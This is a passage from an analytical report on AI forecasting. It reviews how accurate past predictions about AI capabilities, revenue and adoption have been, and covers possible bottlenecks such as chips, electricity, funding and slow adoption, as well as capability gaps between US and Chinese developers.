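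The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo based his uplift estimate partly on a private figure from Greenblatt, who also helped Cotra with her modelling. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's article. Patel, Davidson, and Lifland and colleagues all published shorter timelines within two weeks of the release of METR's assessment, and all cited it. Their agreement comes much more from reading the same report about one company than from three separate discoveries.

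## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

AI forecasts old enough to check have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics. They have mostly overestimated how quickly it would change roads, hospitals and public opinion. Revenue is a large exception, because AI companies have earned much more than forecasters expected.

### Forecasts that were too slow

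In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
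|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

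*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In 2021 forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The real score was far higher. In mid-2022 machine learning experts thought AI would need years before it could write a high school history essay. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write one.

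The largest known error comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, and about 250 people answered for each task. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and to solve long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

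AI reached that point in three years. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

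The survey's sensitivity to wording cannot explain an error this large. When Grace and colleagues asked how long it would take for machines to outperform humans at every task, the answer was 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other. Halving a forecast of 27 years would still leave it far above three. The definition of "feasible" makes the error slightly worse, because a task already counted as feasible if a leading lab could have managed it within a year of deciding to try.

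Expert forecasts were closer by 2025, but still not close enough. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast among 277 experts was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Many of the doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts were badly wrong, but it does show that the historical rate of solutions was a poor guide to what AI would do.

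At least one expert survey got the overall pace of AI progress about right. Levermore (2023) checked the narrow tasks in a 2016 survey and judged that experts had expected AI to reach nine milestones by early 2023. It had reached ten. But the experts were only a little better than chance at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Levermore calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), as 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

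### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

One-year forecasts of benchmark scores have been much more accurate. In late 2024, 421 people began predicting the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
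| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

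Half of these forecasters expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, so they were more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. If they had been given the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, the more optimistic respondents would have tripled it to $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

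Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made the same mistake about revenue and overestimated almost every benchmark. She published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), on 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

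Cotra's median depended mostly on which trend she trusted. The horizon would reach about 17 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, and about 74 hours if it doubled every 89 days, METR's fastest measured rate. She chose a figure a little above the long-run trend.

In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra withdrew her forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then. She gave little weight to the 12-hour estimate but was impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR's January tasks cannot show which guess was better, because they cannot reliably measure horizons as long as 24 hours.

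Cotra's other forecasts from the same day have been more accurate. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of 2026, and in August it was on course for about 167. She also listed five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do, including writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result makes that prediction look wrong, but Cotra had expected to be wrong about roughly one of the five.

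The AI Futures Project's August model also forecast progress that was too slow. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group inferred in November. The size of the error depends on METR's estimate, however, and at the low end of the range that METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold.

### Promises that came too early

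Forecasts that AI would soon replace whole occupations have a worse record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began publishing predictions with specific dates on 1 January 2018 because he thought hype was misleading the public. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), he recalls that people feared at the time that truck driving jobs were about to disappear. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported that authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets after the vehicles caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency services and injured bystanders.

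Driverless taxis have since spread to more cities, so the promoters were more wrong about the date than about the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares driverless cars to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. The capability builds up quickly, but companies have to introduce it city by city and satisfy each regulator in turn.

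In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later AI helps to read many scans, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

Company leaders have also forecast when AI would automate their own industry. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. This was far too early for the software industry as a whole but much closer to correct for the leading AI companies, and Amodei's wording was ambiguous about whose code he meant.

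### How *AI 2027* has done

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote. They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as predicted and 50% means that it was half as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

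The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, and the authors settled on roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and the median prediction scored 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than predictions about capabilities.

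In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90%, but they had also changed what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 computing predictions, where it had mostly been on schedule. The higher grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI had caught up with the scenario.

The least stable grade is for research uplift, AI's effect on the pace of progress, which nobody can observe directly. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had assessed the scenario, one of the authors explained that the grade was only 17% mostly because their estimate of the starting point had changed. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. The authors later decided that uplift in April 2025 had been lower than they had assumed, which put reality behind schedule from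 the start. Lifland and colleagues report that in November, nine months after the 17% grade, they calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario.

The authors say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. They had expected many more people to name AI as an important issue, but the survey they used showed no increase. They suspect the survey is a poor measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

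AI 2027 also misjudged governments and competitors. Its chapter set in mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese Communist Party merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority. Its authors, who say they are not experts on China, had seen no sign of this by August. The scenario was more accurate about Chinese models, placing the best of them about six months behind the leader. ECI scores suggested a gap of about four months, though the authors suspect the true gap is larger. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in February the authors estimated the real lead at two months at most.

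Counting wrong details would be an unfair test of *AI 2027*, because its authors knew that many were unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that they tried to choose the most likely course for the main events and then had to fill in the rest. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Some errors were plain mistakes, such as a published graph of time horizons that showed the wrong curve. Real progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the curve that the model actually produced.

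*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written about six months after the forecast was published, was more favorable. It found progress roughly one month behind schedule, or about 83% of the predicted pace (five months of progress in six), which is within the range the forecasters later gave.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

A long-range forecast can be shown to be too slow long before it can be shown to be too fast. If a forecaster in 2023 expected an event in 2050 and it happens in 2026, the error is immediately obvious, but if it won't happen until 2080, nobody can know the forecast was wrong until after 2050. When a promise has a short deadline, people can see within a few years that it was missed. This difference alone would make cautious researchers look too slow and confident executives look too fast, even if both groups made errors in both directions. Forecasts of AI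 performance on a set date, such as the end of 2025, avoid this problem, and those were mostly close on benchmarks.

The samples are also smaller than they seem. The 2022 tournament's four main AI results all depended on language models getting better at reasoning and answering questions, so a single underestimate of that progress could have caused all four misses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that includes grades for its own predictions, reports a score of 38% for geopolitics, based on only four forecasts.

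Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous. The State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as hits, or 48%, and reaches 57% by giving half credit for 13 partial hits. It graded five of its ten forecasts for the most recent year as partial hits. The report publishes a reason for each grade, so readers can dispute them. Many of its misses set too early a date, such as a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year.

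Wording can decide whether a forecast was right. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median answer of December 2035 to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). The question requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof, the most famous result in AI mathematics, would not count as it stands, because Alpöge worked with Claude and released it as code. Some LEAP respondents gave low probabilities because the Millennium Prize rules impose a two-year wait before an award, a delay unrelated to what AI can do.

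Survey organisers can misread the answers too. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that 23% of their fellow panel members would later say AI progress had been rapid. The institute presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a critic objected (*Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

Famous failed forecasts are weak evidence because anyone can collect them after the event, and a believer in fast progress would choose different ones from a sceptic. Surveys with questions fixed in advance are better, but researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this selection effect among the known biases of expert surveys. It should make forecast dates too early, so it cannot explain why the mathematics forecasts were decades too late.

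Even a forecaster with a good record on benchmarks may be wrong about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy was likewise almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk. Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore predict next year's benchmark scores equally well and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

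## What could slow progress or delay its effects?

AI may improve more slowly than forecasters expect, or it may improve on schedule but take years to change companies, armies and governments. Chips, electricity and money limit the pace of progress, but a shortage would have to be severe to move a milestone from 2028 past 2031. Slow adoption could easily delay AI's effect on jobs for that long, but it would do much less to slow an AI company that uses its own models for research.

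### How severe would a slowdown have to be?

A milestone that would arrive in December 2028 at today's pace of progress is 24 months away, counting from December 2026. To slip past 2031, it would have to take more than 60 months, so the average pace would have to fall below 40% of today's. If the slowdown began only in December 2027, half of the progress would already have happened. The other half would then have to take more than four years instead of one, which would require an average pace below 25% of today's.

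A shortage of computing power affects only part of this progress, because software improves too. The formula that Cotra used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration also works for a slowdown:

pace = s × software pace + (1 − s) × compute pace

Here *s* is the share of today's progress that comes from software, and each pace is relative to today's. The table shows when the milestone would arrive.

| Change from December 2026 | If software supplies half of progress | If it supplies two-thirds |
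|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows half as fast | August 2029 | April 2029 |
| Training compute stops growing | December 2030 | December 2029 |
| Training compute stops growing and software improves half as fast | December 2034 | December 2032 |

Even if training compute stopped growing entirely, software progress would also have to slow, by a fifth in the first case and by two-fifths in the second. It could well slow that much, since researchers need chips for their experiments too. The dates also assume a steady pace. Forecasts that rely on AI speeding up its own development are more sensitive to an early slowdown, because it would also postpone the speed-up.

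### Chips and electricity

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Measured AI progress sped up after early 2024, just as growth in chip sales slowed. A second slowdown of the same size would reduce that growth to about 1.6-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed in proportion, the milestone would come four to eight months later, as in the first row of the table.

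Slower chip sales would also take time to affect AI companies. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips already in use amount to about 1.1 years of current sales. If sales then stayed flat and no chips wore out, the world's AI computing power would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. The leading developers could grow faster by taking a larger share, since Epoch AI finds that they use only a minority of the total. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips could quadruple its computing power by raising its share to 40%. But that would match only one year of OpenAI's recent growth, which has been about fourfold a year, and very few companies could do it at once.

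A shortage of electricity would limit progress less than a shortage of chips, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that computing power per watt rose by about a third a year. If a company's electricity supply stopped growing but it kept replacing old chips at the same rate, that gain would continue, and the milestone would arrive between August 2029 and March 2030.

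Neither limit has stopped construction so far. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a 2025 study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI looked for bottlenecks that could end the growth in training by 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each one.

An earlier warning about computing power concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Epoch AI reports that in early 2025 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding this training at the then-current rate for only one or two more years. Nearly two years later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Anthropic may have reached that limit, but if so, other improvements have more than made up for it.

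### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

If Anthropic's spending kept growing at this rate, it would reach about $640 billion a year by autumn 2028, roughly Walmart's annual revenue, and $41 trillion by autumn 2031, about a third of today's world output. Spending growth therefore has to slow before 2031, though not necessarily before 2028. A shortage of money is thus a greater risk for milestones that have already slipped for some other reason, because a developer that still needs ten times the computing power in 2029 may be unable to pay for it.

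Much of the data center construction depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, so the pace of construction depends more on investors. AI-related shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive.

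Customers could pay for the expansion instead. If the leading developer's revenue grew five- to sevenfold a year, as the AI Futures Project assumes, it would grow faster than Anthropic's computing costs. But if revenue only doubled each year while those costs quadrupled, the ratio of costs to revenue would double annually, and the company would need more money from investors each year.

A funding crisis that froze training compute at today's level would delay the milestone to December 2030 at the latest. The crisis would delay it past 2031 only if it also slowed software progress, for example by forcing companies to lay off researchers or run fewer experiments.

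### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The votes took place in ten states. Voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

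Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and the others each apply to one community or site, so a developer can usually build elsewhere. Residents are also more likely to demand a vote where a project is unpopular, which makes the results weak evidence of national opinion.

Opponents would slow AI progress substantially only if they stopped data centres from getting more electricity across the whole country and companies could not build abroad. Even then, the milestone would arrive by March 2030 on the calculation above, unless software slowed too. The votes may matter more as evidence of how quickly institutions respond. Voters acted while companies were still building, which counts a little against the claim that institutions will respond too late, but land use is one of the few parts of AI development that local voters control.

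### Tasks that a computer cannot check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt. Testing a piece of code may take seconds, so a model can practise millions of times. Nobody can score a business plan that quickly, because its success may take years to become clear and depends on much besides the plan.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that automating court filings would change the legal profession far more than automating the sorting of legal requests by subject. Sorting has clear right answers, but lawyers can reasonably disagree about the best way to write a filing.

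Real-world practice can also be slow because mistakes are expensive. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Driverless cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took over two decades because companies had to test them cautiously on real roads. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how Waymo's cars once crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Faults like this are hard to find without releasing the product.

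Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, identifies the main disagreement. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asks whether skills could instead transfer from fields where training data is plentiful. METR's November evaluations are some evidence of transfer, because models became much better at designing evaluations within a year. But the 33-fold gap that Naam found between METR-style horizons and OpenAI's internal one suggests much of the skill doesn't transfer yet.

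For this gap to cause a three-year delay, it would have to be about 330-fold if horizons on hard-to-check work double at the rate METR measured for models since 2023. At METR's slower long-run rate, a 48-fold gap would be enough, which is not far above what OpenAI's data imply. A forecaster who already requires a very long horizon before calling a job automated has allowed for some of this gap, so adding the full delay would count that part twice. The delay should be longest for TED-AI, which has to master fields such as medicine and management, and shortest for an Automated Coder.

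### Consistency on easy questions

An AI system may be able to do a task but still be too unreliable to do it unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The Google researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this consistency measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points on consistency.

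GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its errors were random, the second figure would be only 70% (0.978^16), but they cluster on a few questions. Clustered errors are easier to work around because a company can learn which tasks to keep for people. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

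The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People also got some wrong, scoring 90.8% on the original question in each group even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human consistency score for comparison.

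Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning raised one Google model's consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Poor vision hinders robots and office work with charts more than it hinders AI research, which is mostly code and text.

Reliability would have to improve quite slowly to cause a three-year delay. Suppose an employer tolerates one error in 10,000 attempts and the best model's error rate is 2.2%, as on this test. The error rate would have to halve about eight times, so the wait would last past 2031 only if each halving took about eight months or longer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra by November. That is faster than one halving every eight months, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement may be partly chance.

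### Why adoption takes time

Even a capable and reliable system changes little until people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that large economic effects will take decades, however fast methods improve.

Firms take time to benefit from a new technology because they have to reorganise around it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factories gained little from swapping steam engines for electric motors until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each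 one.

Safety checks and laws add further delay. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration supervise medical devices to catch failures like this. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 systems that make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still use decades-old statistical methods.

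Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

The history of electricity may be a poor guide, however, because electric motors could not redesign a factory. A TED-AI could interview employees, write down what they know and reorganise the work. New companies built around AI could also take customers from old ones that change too slowly. This would shorten the delay inside firms, but drug trials and legal approvals would still take time. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that some social effects of chatbots, such as the spread of AI companions, surprised most observers. People can use those products without waiting for an employer to reorganise.

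### What business use, revenue and jobs show

Surveys of firms fit the slow-adoption view well. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 firms for the Banque de France and found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, but mostly in a limited or experimental way. Of the firms that used it, 31% had seen productivity gains, or only about a fifth of all firms. For 38% of firms, the main obstacle was having too few uses for it. The firms expect larger gains over the next three years and a moderate reduction in jobs.

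Revenue has grown much faster than forecasters predicted, which is the best evidence against slow adoption. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of only $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about 0.03% of world output. If that grew fivefold a year, it would reach $3.8 trillion, or about 3% of today's output, by the end of 2028, and adoption that takes decades would look very unlikely. If it doubled each year, it would reach about $240 billion by then and $1.9 trillion by the end of 2031. A few industries, such as software, could account for much of the growth, so total revenue doesn't show how evenly AI is being adopted.

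The employment studies of 2026 found little effect on the total number of jobs and a possible effect on young people:

| Country | Young workers | Employment overall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In AI-exposed jobs, employment at ages 22–25 is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs | No widespread displacement |
| France | Permanent hiring fell more in AI-exposed jobs | No significant difference between firms that use AI intensively and others |
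| Canada | Jobs are harder to find, but there is little evidence that AI is the cause | Not covered here |

The American figures come from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll data up to June 2026. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

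Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms but shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer contracts were ending as well, which helps explain how hiring could fall without a clear drop in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. A Statistics Canada study, covered in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), gives a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect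 on employment, partly because firms' use of it is still modest.

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict these results, but the early years of a fast transition would probably look much the same. The results also describe the effects of AI that could not yet replace most workers, so they provide little evidence of how quickly employers would adopt a system that could.

### What slow adoption does not delay

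An AI company can benefit from automating its own research without customers, new laws or reorganised factories. Its staff know the technology, can correct its faults themselves and rarely need a regulator's approval for an experiment. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use, so the speed of research has little effect on them. They also expect AI research to be automated gradually. Their reply is convincing for power that depends on customers and employers, but some forms of power depend on neither.

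| Form of power | What has to happen outside the AI company | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI research | Almost nothing, if the company has enough chips | No |
| Cyberattacks | Targets have weaknesses that they have not fixed | No |
| Income and market power | Customers buy the products and find uses for them | Partly |
| Government by fewer officials | Ministries adopt AI, and the law allows it | Yes, unless leaders remove the legal obstacles |
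| Military force | Armed forces test, buy and trust the systems | Unclear |
| Employers' power over workers | Many employers replace human labour | Yes, probably for years |

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that defenders can use the same tools, and that society should invest in protecting hospitals, schools and power grids. Epoch AI has detected no rise in the share of American adults who experience cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, but a survey of the public would probably miss a secret attack on a government or a rival company.

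*AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out military AI, which involves classified capabilities, and this is the largest gap in its argument. Armies also have to test equipment and train soldiers, so they may well adopt AI slowly too, but a government that fears an attack may accept risks that a hospital would not.

Slow adoption could also make a research lead harder to notice. If a company automated its research in 2028 while most employers were still experimenting with AI, employment and productivity figures could look normal for years. A government that waited for those figures to change would not act until AI adoption had spread, long after the company had gained its lead.

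## Would fast progress widen the gaps between companies and between countries?

An AI company that automates its research can pull ahead without waiting for customers or regulators, but its rivals will be trying to do the same. Its lead is the time a rival would need to reach its current capability. On public tests, the top American companies are a few months apart, and most estimates put the best Chinese models about four to seven months behind the best American ones. Faster progress would make each month of lead a larger gap in capability. Whether the advantage would last depends on how quickly followers can copy the leader and how many chips they have.

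### How large are the gaps today?

The table shows Epoch AI's ECI scores for some leading public models in spring 2026. The last column converts each gap into time, assuming that scores rise by 15 points a year.

| Company | Model | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.5 |
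| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.5 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 7.5 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 7.5 |

The order of the American companies is uncertain, because the confidence intervals for their scores overlap almost entirely.

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anybody with enough chips can run the models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. The same comparison in October 2025 gave three months. Four months may be too low, since the top score usually takes more than six months to rise by 8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example,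 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 and came out more than eight months later.

Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that the gap has recently narrowed. NDTV reports that the institute puts the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

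Some other measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Percentages like these are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of a test. A model that scores 96% is only 3 points ahead of one that scores 93%, but makes just over half as many mistakes.

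Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, revived the dispute. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model, but an independent index also ranked Kimi K3 third in the world.

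The gap in computing power is much larger. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, so the true ratio could be quite different.

More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, which was released two months later. But Grok 4 scored only 2.5 points higher.

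### Unreleased models

All these comparisons leave out companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous and gave no figure for the gap, but an Anthropic mathematician did use an unreleased version of Claude for the Riemann proof.

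In August, Anthropic confirmed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that it did not plan to release it. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, a 2026 Axios report, adds that Model 2 was a smaller step up than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Companies can also withhold some of a model's capabilities. When OpenAI announced Astra, it limited the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

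If the leader waits longer than the follower before releasing a model, release dates understate its lead:

true lead = lead by release date + leader's wait − follower's wait

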